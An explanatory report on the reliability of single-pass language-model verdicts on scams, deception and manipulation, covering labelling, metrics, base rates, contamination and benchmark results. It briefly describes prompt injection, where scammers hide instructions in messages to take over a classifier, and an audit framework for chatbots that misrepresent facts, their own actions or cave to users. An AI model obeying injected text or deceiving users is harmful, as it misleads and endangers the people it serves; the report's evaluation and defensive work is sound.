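# How reliable language models are when they judge deception and manipulation in a single pass

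## What a one-pass verdict is and where it is used

A language model can sort honest messages from fraudulent ones without special training for the task. Someone gives it a message and asks whether it is a scam. A single-pass classifier is a language model that reads the message or conversation once and returns a label, called its verdict, with no intermediate steps that anyone can inspect. The same method can produce verdicts on deception and manipulation, which overlap with fraud but differ from it.

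Suppose a person receives this text: "Tax Office: you owe $1,840. Pay today at the Bitcoin machine on Mill Road or we will issue a warrant for your arrest." There are several ways to have a model judge it.

The simplest way to get a one-pass verdict is to ask for only a label. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models this way. Each model was told to classify the input as Scam, Clean or Uncertain and print only the result, so the whole output for the tax text would be one word.

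Another way is to ask for written reasoning before the label, which researchers call a chain of thought. Topcuoglu and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asks for the best argument that the text is a scam, then the best argument that it is clean, and then the classification. A model might write that tax authorities do not collect debts through Bitcoin machines, and on the other side that people do sometimes owe tax. (Oddly, the prompt also tells the model to answer with a single word and nothing else, so no model can follow all of it.)

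A structured evaluation divides the judgement into separate questions and combines the answers by a stated rule. For the tax text, the questions might be whether the sender claims to speak for an authority, whether the message demands an unusual form of payment, and whether it threatens harm unless the reader acts quickly. If the rule is to flag any message with at least two "yes" answers, the tax text is flagged because all three answers are "yes". Someone who disagrees with the result can see which answer to dispute.

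Of these methods, only the bare label is single-pass. It remains single-pass when the prompt includes more material. In another test, Topcuoglu and colleagues put a list of twelve common warning signs before the message, such as urgency and requests for unusual payment, but still asked for one word, so the model left no record of which signs it had found. A model that reasons in private and shows only its label also counts as single-pass, since nobody outside can inspect the reasoning. Bare labels can frustrate the people who have to act on them. Microsoft added written explanations to one of its email security tools in July 2025 because results such as "Threats found" had given administrators "limited insight" into the reasoning (soumyamishra, 2025, *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*). However, written reasons may not report what produced the label.

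### Scams, phishing, deception and manipulation

Topcuoglu and colleagues define an online scam as a form of social engineering that exploits trust, fear or urgency to steal money or sensitive information. A stranger who chats with someone for weeks and then recommends a fake investment site is running a scam. Phishing is a common type of scam in which a message poses as legitimate to obtain credentials, money or access. For example, a phishing email may appear to come from a company's IT department and link to a copy of its login page.

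Deception and manipulation are broader terms, and neither has to involve theft. Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief, and a true statement can do that. Suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident. If it has, and the seller truthfully replies "It passed its inspection last month", the seller has deceived the buyer.

Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting emotion or weakness, or by applying pressure, rather than by giving good reasons. An insurance agent might write to a recent widow: "Your husband died with no cover. Your children only have you now. Sign tonight." Even if both statements about her family are true, the message exploits her grief and rushes her decision. A colleague who says "I've already eaten" to get out of lunch is lying but not manipulating anyone. A friend who misremembers when the pharmacy closes says something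 false without deceiving or manipulating.

Fraudulent messages often combine deception and manipulation. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 8,564 fraud messages for testing language models, gives an example in which the sender claims that an uncle at the housing department has shared a "priority portal". The sender asks for the reader's full name and parts of their Social Security and bank account numbers. The claim about the uncle and the portal is deceptive. Follow-up messages manipulate the reader by setting a deadline of 2:30 that afternoon and saying "you deserve a break".

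A developer therefore has to decide which question to ask the model. A manipulation classifier should flag the insurance agent's message, but a scam classifier should not. Fact-checking would help in the housing portal case but not in the widow's.

Some messages do not contain enough information to tell whether they are scams. Yang and colleagues describe a job advert that praises a "positive customer service spirit" and lists health insurance and a pension plan. It could be for a real job or bait for identity theft. They removed such cases from their collection. Topcuoglu and colleagues kept messages that even expert annotators could not classify without further information, such as the sender's address, and labelled them Uncertain. These made up 802 of their 2,742 public samples, or 29%. A classifier limited to "scam" and "not a scam" has to guess on such messages.

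### How a language model produces a label

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each prediction, it computes a probability for every token that could follow the input. A developer can use the model as a classifier by writing the input so that the natural continuation is a label.

Suppose that after the tax text the model gives "Scam" a probability of 70%, "Clean" 20% and "Uncertain" 10%. The software around the model then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 91%, 7% and 2%. At 0.1, the software picks "Scam" practically every time. A related setting,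 top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, only "Scam" would remain.

Topcuoglu and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for each setting. They note that low randomness usually suits classification because it makes the output more consistent. But at a low temperature, the model prints the same label whether it gave "Scam" a probability of 55% or 99%, so a user who sees only the label cannot tell how close the decision was. A developer with access to the probabilities can use them as a score.

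The message being judged sits in the same input as the instructions for judging it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for email. A system prompt sets the model's role and priorities, for instance telling it to "err on the side of caution". A user prompt contains the email and the task, such as "Evaluate this email. Answer 1 or 0." Special markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but the model predicts the label from the whole sequence.

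This means that a scammer writes part of the classifier's input. The scammer can exploit this through prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model inside the message. Litvak cites a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues that such instructions can take control of a model without the user's knowledge. But a scammer can also influence the prediction without knowing that a model is involved. Litvak's own tests used phishing emails meant to fool people, which a language model had written around real malicious links. The classifier bases its prediction on the whole email, including its reassuring wording.

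### Filters, advisers and agents

A filter acts before the recipient sees the message. In 2024, Microsoft added a language model to the filter in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The model analyses the intent of an email, the system assigns the threat to a category such as payroll fraud or gift card scam, and the filter removes the email. Microsoft states in its documentation that the product uses large and small language models alongside other machine learning models, so the final decision does not rest on one model's verdict. Google credits language models with catching 20% more spam in Gmail.

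When a filter misses a scam, the message reaches the inbox, where the recipient may still recognise it. A false alarm can be harder to correct, because the filter keeps a real invoice or job offer out of the inbox and the recipient may not know to look for it.

An adviser gives its verdict to a person, who decides what to do. One example is the scam warnings for text messages that Google launched in March 2025. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, AI on the phone looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people outside the user's contacts, and the user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. In February 2026 Google extended the feature with its Gemini language model on some recent phones in the US, Canada and the UK. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, this was meant to catch job offer and romance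 scams, which manipulate people gradually and lack the typical warning signs. Pogorelec's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced an optional mode in which larger Gemini models in the cloud assess the context of a conversation and the intent of an unknown sender.

Other organisations have built similar advisers. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes work by Google DeepMind and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, on small language models that look for scams in private chats without sending the messages off the phone. The two organisations have also developed AntiScam Pango, an app that checks notifications from services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026).

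Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a dedicated product. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an investigator who pasted a screenshot of a fake recruitment text into ChatGPT, which identified it as a scam. Jack Stubbs, a threat investigator at the company, estimates in OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* that such "scam checks" account for around 15 million messages a month. That figure does not show how often the answers were right.

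When an adviser flags an honest message, the user loses some time and perhaps some trust in the sender. If false alarms are frequent, the user may start to ignore the warnings. A miss can do more damage than having no adviser, because a worried person who is told that a message looks fine may stop worrying. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page for the version that monitors phone calls, tells users that the feature "is not 100% accurate" and to stay cautious with unknown numbers.

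Litvak studied email assistants that act as agents, deciding without human involvement whether to follow or block the links in an email. If the agent misses an attack, the attack succeeds, because the agent opens the link before anyone can object. This may lead to stolen credentials or a compromised account. If the agent raises a false alarm, it refuses to open a genuine document or meeting invitation, and the user's task stalls. Litvak argues that an agent is strictly more dangerous than an adviser, because a person can still catch an adviser's error.

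### Measuring the verdicts

These two kinds of error need separate measures. In the invented example below, a classifier has judged 100 messages, of which 20 are scams.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of scams that the classifier flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest messages that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
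- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams: 16 of 24, or about 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.73.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flagged all 100 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average would be 60%, but F1 would be only 33%.

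The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of warnings that are wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is 10%, but 8 of the 24 warnings (33%) are wrong. The difference matters for WhatsApp's Scam Alert, an optional feature that Meta (2026) released in a limited test in August 2026. It uses a small text classifier on the phone, which may or may not be a language model. To protect privacy, Meta automatically collects only the number of warnings and the number of times users respond by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. It receives message content only if a user reports a chat, or marks it as trusted and agrees to share the last five messages received. Meta describes the response counts as essential for measuring the false positive rate, but they directly measure how often users reject a warning, which is closer to a measure of precision. Calculating the false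 positive rate would also require the number of honest messages the classifier checked, and calculating recall would require the number of scams it missed. User responses can also be wrong, because a victim who believes the scammer will mark the chat as trusted.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 88% in the table, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 80%. Microsoft advertises that the language models in its email product detect attacker intent with "99.99% accuracy". If accuracy has its ordinary meaning there, and one email in 10,000 were malicious, a filter that let everything through would do equally well. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are fraudulent.

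AUROC applies to classifiers that return a score, such as the probability of the token "Scam". It is the chance that a randomly chosen scam scores higher than a randomly chosen honest message, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 scams and 80 honest messages form 1,600 pairs. If the scam scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. When the classifier returns only labels, many pairs are tied, and counting each tie as half a pair gives 0.85 for the table.

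A developer turns scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold above which the classifier flags a message. Lowering the threshold catches more scams but also flags more honest messages, while the AUROC stays the same. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The operator of an email filter might accept some missed scams to avoid losing real invoices, while the developer of an agent that opens links might accept blocking some genuine links to avoid opening malicious ones.

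## Building a fair test

Recall, precision and the other measures all compare a classifier's verdicts with correct labels, so someone has to decide what those labels are. For fraud, there is often a fact to check, such as whether the tax office sent the text. Deception is harder to label because it seems to depend on what the sender had in mind. With manipulation, people also disagree about where ordinary persuasion ends.

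### Defining deception without reading minds

The annotators who label test items can read a transcript but can't see what the sender was thinking. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ASSERT* when they designed a procedure at Microsoft for auditing AI systems. Their worked example is deception by a chatbot, which they define as "material conversational misrepresentation", something an annotator can observe.

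The definition uses a reference basis, meaning the facts, documents and records the test designer has declared true. A chatbot misrepresents something if its reply conflicts with the reference basis or presents a claim as certain or verified when the reference basis leaves it open. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. A reply can misrepresent by implication or omission as well as by direct statement.

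A car seller might answer a question about accidents with "It passed its inspection last month." If the reference basis includes a repair bill from a crash, the answer is a misleading omission, although every word is true. Without the repair bill, an annotator has no grounds for that label, however evasive the answer sounds.

Fogliato and colleagues considered two narrower definitions and rejected both. One would have limited deception to intentional, strategic falsehoods, but a transcript does not show intent. The other would have counted only plainly false statements about the outside world, such as "the status is approved" when the record shows it is pending. This definition would miss omissions, invented sources, a chatbot's false claims about its own actions, and cases where the chatbot gives in to a user's mistaken view over several turns.

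The definition of misrepresentation leaves out fiction, role-play and trivial errors. A clear and timely hedge can also stop a reply from counting as a misrepresentation. A later correction does not cancel a misrepresentation, because the user may already have acted on the original reply.

Because this definition ignores intent, it can count honest mistakes as deception. Most people would not say that a friend who misremembers when the pharmacy closes has deceived anyone, but the friend's answer would count if the opening hours were in the reference basis and the listener was relying on them. Fogliato and colleagues accept this and make no claims about intent. The developer of a scam classifier may not want to accept it, since a shop that quotes last month's price by mistake would get the same label as a fraudster who invents one. One remedy is to ask annotators a second question, such as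 whether the sender is using a false identity to obtain money or access.

Establishing the correct answers also takes more work when the messages come from strangers. In a chatbot audit, the designer invents the scenario, so they know the facts. For a suspicious email, someone has to find out who owns the linked domain or ask the bank named in the email whether it sent the message.

Even a detailed definition of deception leaves room for interpretation. Fogliato and colleagues had language models apply one to 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. Changing only how much evidence the judging model needed before flagging a conversation raised the share it passed as free of deception from about 80% to above 90%. Two judging models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed similar shares but often flagged different conversations. Both flagged 10, and only one of them flagged another 26. Opus 4.7 more often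 objected to mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often objected to literal factual errors. A labelling guide therefore needs to state how much evidence a label requires and give borderline examples.

### How people label manipulation

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early collection of manipulative conversations that later researchers have reused. Seventeen college students labelled its 4,000 dialogues, which come from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and first answered whether it contained elements of mental manipulation. If so, they chose up to three of 11 techniques, such as intimidation or feigning innocence. They then said whether the dialogue had a victim and which vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem, the manipulator had targeted. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

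Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Read literally, this definition covers a salesperson who gives a customer good reasons to buy. So annotators have to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation themselves, which probably explains some of their disagreement.

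All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 73%, and split two to one on the rest, so any two annotators of the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who each answered "yes" at random to two thirds of the dialogues would still agree on 56% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

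kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation here gives (0.82 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.59. Wang and colleagues report 0.596, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Agreement was even lower in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), where five students labelled each multi-person conversation and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

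Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, labelled specific techniques instead of manipulation as a whole. They collected reports from websites where people describe scams, and labelled 1,126 of them for nine psychological techniques, including authority, urgency, liking and "phantom riches", the promise of unrealistic gains. A language model proposed techniques for each report and quoted a passage to support each one. After a practice round, three graduate researchers in computer science then checked the proposals using a table of definitions and examples. Two people reviewed each report independently, and a third joined if discussion did not settle a disagreement.

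This method saves time, but it makes the labels depend on the model's proposals. In an error analysis, the model had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.77. The recall is more worrying than the low precision, because the reviewers could remove wrong proposals. Ma and colleagues write that the model rarely missed relevant techniques, so the reviewers could concentrate on checking its proposals instead of searching each report themselves. But a recall of 0.77 suggests that it missed almost a quarter of them. Some of these misses may have been passages that the model found but assigned to the wrong technique, which a reviewer could notice. Reviewers were less likely to notice a technique that the model had not proposed.

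Ma and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed, but Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) report agreement for a similar task in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*. They turned the nine techniques into questions that annotators answer with yes, no or unknown, and added two more. Two annotators answered the questions for 228 victim reports, with an average kappa of 0.68.

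Agreement varied widely between questions. It was 0.88 for authority (whether the perpetrator claimed to represent a government body, law enforcement or a company) and 0.48 for liking (whether the perpetrator built rapport through romance, flattery or emotional connection). Part of the gap may be statistical, since fewer than 30 reports involved liking and kappa is unstable for rare labels. But a claim to be from the police is also easier to identify than the point at which friendliness becomes flattery, so questions about specific acts are likely to produce more consistent labels.

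### How disagreement limits the top score

Suppose a model matches 90% of the majority labels in *MentalManip*. Whether it could have done much better depends on why the annotators disagreed.

In one scenario, every dialogue has a right answer, and each of three annotators gets it wrong 10% of the time through carelessness. All three would agree on 73% of the dialogues, the same rate as in *MentalManip*. The majority would be wrong on about 3%, so a perfect model would score about 97%.

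In the other scenario, people in general are evenly divided on 36% of the dialogues and all agree on the rest. Three annotators would split on three quarters of the divided dialogues, which again leaves 73% unanimous. But the majority label on a divided dialogue depends on which three people happened to read it. A model could expect to match only half of those labels, so its best expected score is 82%.

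The same rate of agreement is therefore consistent with a ceiling of either 97% or 82%. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a study of how people label data, notes that disagreement on subjective matters such as hate speech often reflects real differences in interpretation rather than annotator error. If the same is true of manipulation, the ceiling is closer to 82%, and a model that scored 95% might have learned the habits of particular annotators or seen the labels during training. Small improvements near the ceiling are weak evidence that a model's judgment has improved.

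A developer can also check whether the model agrees with human annotators as well as they agree with each other. Wen and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average kappa with the two annotators was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between the annotators. This comparison cannot show that the model was better than the annotators, because their answers were the standard.

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing contested items. Wang and colleagues offer a version of their collection with only the 2,915 dialogues that annotators labelled unanimously. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, tried to include only items on which most annotators agreed. Removing contested items makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real use, which includes difficult conversations.

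Some people find even unanimous items hard. For *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), researchers trained student annotators, then tested them on 100 of the unanimous *MentalManip* dialogues and required a score of 85% to pass. A model that scores 90% on such dialogues would meet that standard, but it may do much worse on the dialogues people disagreed about.

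A test is better if it keeps the contested items and records how each annotator voted. The developer can then report separate scores for unanimous and split items. If the classifier returns probabilities, the developer can also check whether they are closer to 50% on the split items.

### When the text cannot settle the matter

Annotators cannot label some messages from the text alone, such as a job advert that could be real or bait for identity theft. Topcuoglu and colleagues gave an Uncertain label to 34% of the messages they took from a Reddit forum about scams, 27% of those they found through Google Images and 24% of those they bought from participants. Without that option, annotators would have had to guess many of these labels, and the test would have penalised models for guessing differently.

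A developer should not infer a message's label from its source. Topcuoglu and colleagues asked paid participants for screenshots of legitimate messages and received 857, but annotators labelled only 376 of them Clean. They labelled 279 as scams and 202 as Uncertain.

An "uncertain" label creates a loophole, because a classifier that always answers "uncertain" never makes a false accusation or clears a scam. Accuracy on only the messages a classifier judges can therefore be misleading. Suppose one classifier judges all 1,000 messages in a test and gets 850 right, while another judges 600, gets 570 right and marks the other 400 "uncertain". The first is 85% accurate and the second is 95% accurate on the messages it judged, but the second leaves 400 messages for someone else to deal with. Developers should report the share of messages judged alongside the accuracy.

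It also helps to store two labels for each message, one for what it turned out to be and one for whether a careful reader could have known that from the information given to the classifier. A missed scam harms the victim either way, but if a careful reader could have recognised it, a better model or prompt may help. If not, the classifier needs more information, such as the sender's address.

### The mix of honest and fraudulent messages

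Many tests contain a much higher proportion of fraud than an ordinary inbox. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 2,500 phishing emails and 2,500 legitimate ones. Topcuoglu and colleagues use about twice as many scams as legitimate messages. About 70% of the dialogues in *MentalManip* are manipulative.

The mix of scams and honest messages has a large effect on precision. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% checks 100,000 messages. At a base rate of 50%, it catches 47,500 of the 50,000 scams and wrongly flags 2,500 of the 50,000 honest messages, so its precision is 95%.

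At a base rate of 1%, there are 1,000 scams and 99,000 honest messages. The same classifier catches 950 scams and wrongly flags 4,950 honest messages. Only 950 of its 5,900 warnings are correct, a precision of about 16%. The classifier judges each message as accurately as before, but there are now 99 honest messages for every scam.

Higher recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to about 17% if the classifier caught all 1,000 scams. To reach 90% precision, the classifier could raise only one false alarm for every nine scams it caught. If it caught 950 scams, it could wrongly flag only about 106 of the 99,000 honest messages, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.11%.

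The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, still with 100,000 messages and a recall of 95%.

| Base rate | Scams caught | False alarms at a 5% false positive rate | Precision | False positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 0.011% |

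The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Wang and colleagues came across this effect while building *MentalManip*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to find manipulative dialogues in a large collection of film scripts, where manipulation is fairly rare. When they checked 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged, only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%. On the finished dataset, where most dialogues are manipulative, the same model had a precision of about 80%. Different people labelled the two sets, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap.

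A test does not need a realistic base rate. Since a single-pass classifier judges each message separately, a developer can measure recall on a set of scams and the false positive rate on a set of honest messages, then use the formula to calculate precision for the expected base rate. This works only if both sets resemble the messages the classifier will receive in use.

The honest set also has to be large. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* honest messages, a developer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 0.11%, the developer needs about 2,800 honest messages with no false alarms, or more messages if any are flagged. The 645 clean messages that Topcuoglu and colleagues collected could at best show that the rate is below about 0.5%.

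Labelling errors matter more at these low rates. If one in 200 messages labelled honest is really a scam, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. Someone should therefore check every flagged message that was labelled honest before counting it as a false alarm.

### Why good scores can mislead

Many phishing tests use emails that have been public for years. The Nazario corpus, a collection of phishing emails, first appeared in 2005. The Enron corpus contains about 500,000 emails from some 150 of the company's employees. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) lists both among its datasets, and the balanced set of 5,000 emails described above comes entirely from them.

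Many language models have probably been trained on some of these emails, because their training data includes huge amounts of text from the internet. Researchers call this contamination. A model may have memorised a particular email as an example of phishing, or learned to associate the names of Enron executives with honest emails. Either would raise its score without helping it recognise a new scam. Film dialogue carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2", but a model may still recognise a famous scene and use plot summaries from its training data to identify who is manipulating whom.

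Combining old corpora creates another shortcut, even for a model that has never seen them. In the balanced set, the phishing emails date from 2015 or later, while the Enron emails date from around 2000. A classifier could tell many of them apart by age or by references to the energy business, without judging whether anyone is being deceived.

Private or recent messages can help show whether contamination inflated a model's score. Topcuoglu and colleagues had a security company repeat one of their tests on 59,991 private messages, and Llama 3.1 70B classified 60% of them correctly, compared with 61% of the public ones. Contamination therefore probably did not inflate that model's score much. A developer without private data can collect messages sent after the model's training data ends, or reword old messages, change the names and see whether the verdicts change, although rewording may also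 remove some of the evidence.

Organisations that receive reports from users have plenty of recent phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) collected 3.8 million in 13 months and kept 2.9 million after cleaning. It discarded text hidden from the recipient because it was studying what victims see. A developer testing an email filter should keep hidden text if the filter will read it, since phishers often insert invisible text to evade detection.

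A test can also mislead if its honest messages are too clean. Developers sometimes ask a language model to write them, because real emails are private. The results tend to be polite and well organised, with a clear purpose and no pressure. The honest emails in Litvak's phishing tests, for example, were unusually clean. Real inboxes contain genuine fraud alerts, final demands for unpaid bills and adverts for sales that end at midnight. A classifier tested without such messages may raise many more false alarms in use than it did in the test.

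In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers had a model search 6,622 Enron emails for text that might deceive a classifier. It flagged 242 (about 4%), although the researchers did not consider the text intentionally malicious. They recommend filtering such emails out of training data, but removing them from a test would be a mistake because real honest email contains the same oddities.

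A test can also be harder than real use. Wang and colleagues chose their dialogues with a list of 175 key phrases and a manipulation classifier. Their non-manipulative dialogues therefore resemble manipulation more than ordinary conversation does, which probably raises the false positive rate.

People report a scam message when they suspect it or after they have lost money, so collections of reported scams leave out those that nobody recognised or that victims were too embarrassed to mention. Topcuoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples came from posts by people who already had doubts. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of reported scams but only 60% of unreported ones. If half of all scams go unreported, its recall across all scams is about 78%, but a test on reported scams alone would show 95%.

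A report may also contain evidence missing from the original message. In one *PsyScam* report about a toll scam, the writer mentions not having used a toll road for many months. That detail helps a reader recognise the fraud, but it was not in the scammer's text. Of the 1,126 labelled reports, 730 include messages from the scammer, and the rest contain only the victim's account. Ma and colleagues also removed reports shorter than 31 words, so their results may be weak evidence about very short scam messages such as "Hi Mum, this is my new number."

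Victims also leave things out. Wen and colleagues had a model label 10,994 victim reports and found that only 4.9% of the romance scam reports showed the scammer building rapport, which these scams depend on. They suggest that victims may find the emotional details too personal to share, though the model may also have missed subtle cues. Labels based on these reports would greatly understate how often scammers use the technique.

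The best way to find unreported scams is to label a random sample of real messages, with permission from the people involved. This is expensive when fraud is rare. If 1% of messages are scams, annotators would have to read about 10,000 messages to find 100 scams. A developer can reduce the work by labelling most of the messages that look suspicious and a small random share of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full traffic. The random share is necessary because scams that look completely normal will turn up only there.

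### Checklist

- Before labelling starts, write down the definition, the evidence required and several borderline examples.
- Have at least three people label each item, report their kappa and keep their individual votes.
- Allow "uncertain" as a label, and report how often the classifier uses it.
- Measure recall and the false positive rate separately, then calculate precision at the expected base rate.
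- Use enough honest messages to measure the false positive rate you need, including some that look suspicious.
- Include messages newer than the model's training data.
- Label some random traffic as well as reported scams.

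## How accurate one-pass verdicts have been

Published accuracy scores for one-pass verdicts range from little better than guessing to 99%, and the same model can score very differently on different tests. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly judged 97% of the phone conversations in one scam test and 62% of the messages in another. Readers need to know which labels a test allowed and what kinds of messages it contained to interpret its scores.

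### Scam, clean or uncertain

Topcuoglu and colleagues report some of the lowest scores for scam detection. They tested nine models, which had to choose between Scam, Clean and Uncertain. The best model with the plain prompt, which asks for one word, was "ChatGPT 4o1" (apparently OpenAI's o1), with a micro-F1 of 0.641. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each message has one correct label and gets one verdict, so it was right about 64% of the time. GPT-4o scored 62%, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 61%. All nine models are older than the current generation.

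The overall score combines very different results for the three labels. The table gives the share of messages that three of the models labelled correctly. The last column shows the result of answering "Scam" every time.

| Correct label | Messages | o1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Always "Scam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 1,295 | 92% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Clean | 645 | 58% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Uncertain | 802 | 23% | 42% | 4% | 0% |
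| All | 2,742 | 64% | 62% | 48% | 47% |

Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did barely better than a program that always answers "Scam". Its recall and precision imply that it labeled about 96% of the messages as scams. Five of the nine models caught more than 90% of the scams, but recall on clean messages ranged from 2% to 58%. Llama 3 8B would rank first of the nine on scam recall alone.

Most of o1's errors were on messages that the annotators had labelled Uncertain. It mislabelled about 620 of those, compared with about 270 clean messages and 100 scams. It labelled about 81% of the clean messages and scams correctly. Its precision on scams was 66%, so roughly 620 of its "Scam" verdicts were wrong. At least 350 of these must have been for Uncertain messages, because o1 misjudged only about 270 clean ones. Many users would not mind a warning about a message that experts could not rule out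 as a scam.

Topcuoglu and colleagues also sorted 1,026 of the scams by type, and o1 recognised 90% of them. It caught 120 of 121 fake delivery notices and 83 of 84 fake invoices, but only 67 of 92 online shopping scams. A fake shop's advert may read like a real one, and the researchers suggest that shopping and phishing scams often depend on links whose contents the model cannot see.

### Four prompts compared

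Topcuoglu and colleagues repeated the test with three other prompts. One asks for the best argument on each side before the label, and another lists twelve warning signs. The third includes ratings that the researchers looked up for the links in each message on ScamAdviser, a service that rates websites. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Plain | Arguments first | Warning signs | Link ratings |
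|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 35% | 52% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 52% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 58% | 63% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 60% | 61% | 53% |

The list of warning signs helped the smaller models most, mainly by making them better at recognising clean messages. Llama 3.1 8B's recall on clean messages rose from 3% to 42%, while its recall on scams fell only from 96% to 92%. The gain on clean messages is a little surprising, since the list describes only scams. Perhaps the model used the list to judge messages clean when they matched none of the signs. The strongest models gained nothing from the list, and o1 dropped from 64% to 63%.

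Asking for arguments first had mixed effects. Mistral 7B began to label almost everything "Uncertain", and its recall on scams fell from 59% to 10%.

The link ratings hurt GPT-4 Turbo the most, reducing its recall on scams from 83% to 11%. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "Scam" if any link is unsafe, but none for other cases. GPT-4 Turbo may have treated messages without a known bad link as probably legitimate.

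The highest score in the study was 65%, which Llama 3.1 70B reached after seeing ten labelled examples. Changing the temperature and top-p settings changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and no combination of models beat the best single model with the plain prompt.

### Phishing emails and phone scams

Scores are much higher in tests with only two labels and fewer borderline cases. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 safe ones from a public dataset. GPT-4o classified about 95% of the emails correctly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about 94% and xAI's Grok-3 about 88%.

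Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, tested models on transcripts of real phone scams collected by the Korean National Police Agency and a similar number of honest conversations. The honest conversations included financial consultations and simulated calls from real police officers, which should be hard to tell from calls by impostors. GPT-4o was 97% accurate, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 87% accurate.

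Those two scores are only ten points apart, but the models' false positive rates differ far more. Of 1,426 honest conversations, GPT-4o flagged 38 (2.7%) and Gemini flagged 351 (25%). Since about half the test conversations were scams, nearly all of Gemini's errors must have been false alarms. It missed very few scams, but a phone company using it would interrupt a quarter of its customers' honest calls.

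Hasan and colleagues also tested the models at a lower base rate, using 180 safe emails and 20 phishing emails. Precision ranged from 0.34 to 0.84, depending on the model and prompt. All three models had lower precision with a prompt that listed five warning signs than with a short prompt that only asked for a label. Grok-3's precision fell from 0.71 to 0.34. A list of warning signs can raise or lower the number of false alarms, so a developer has to test it with the model they plan to use.

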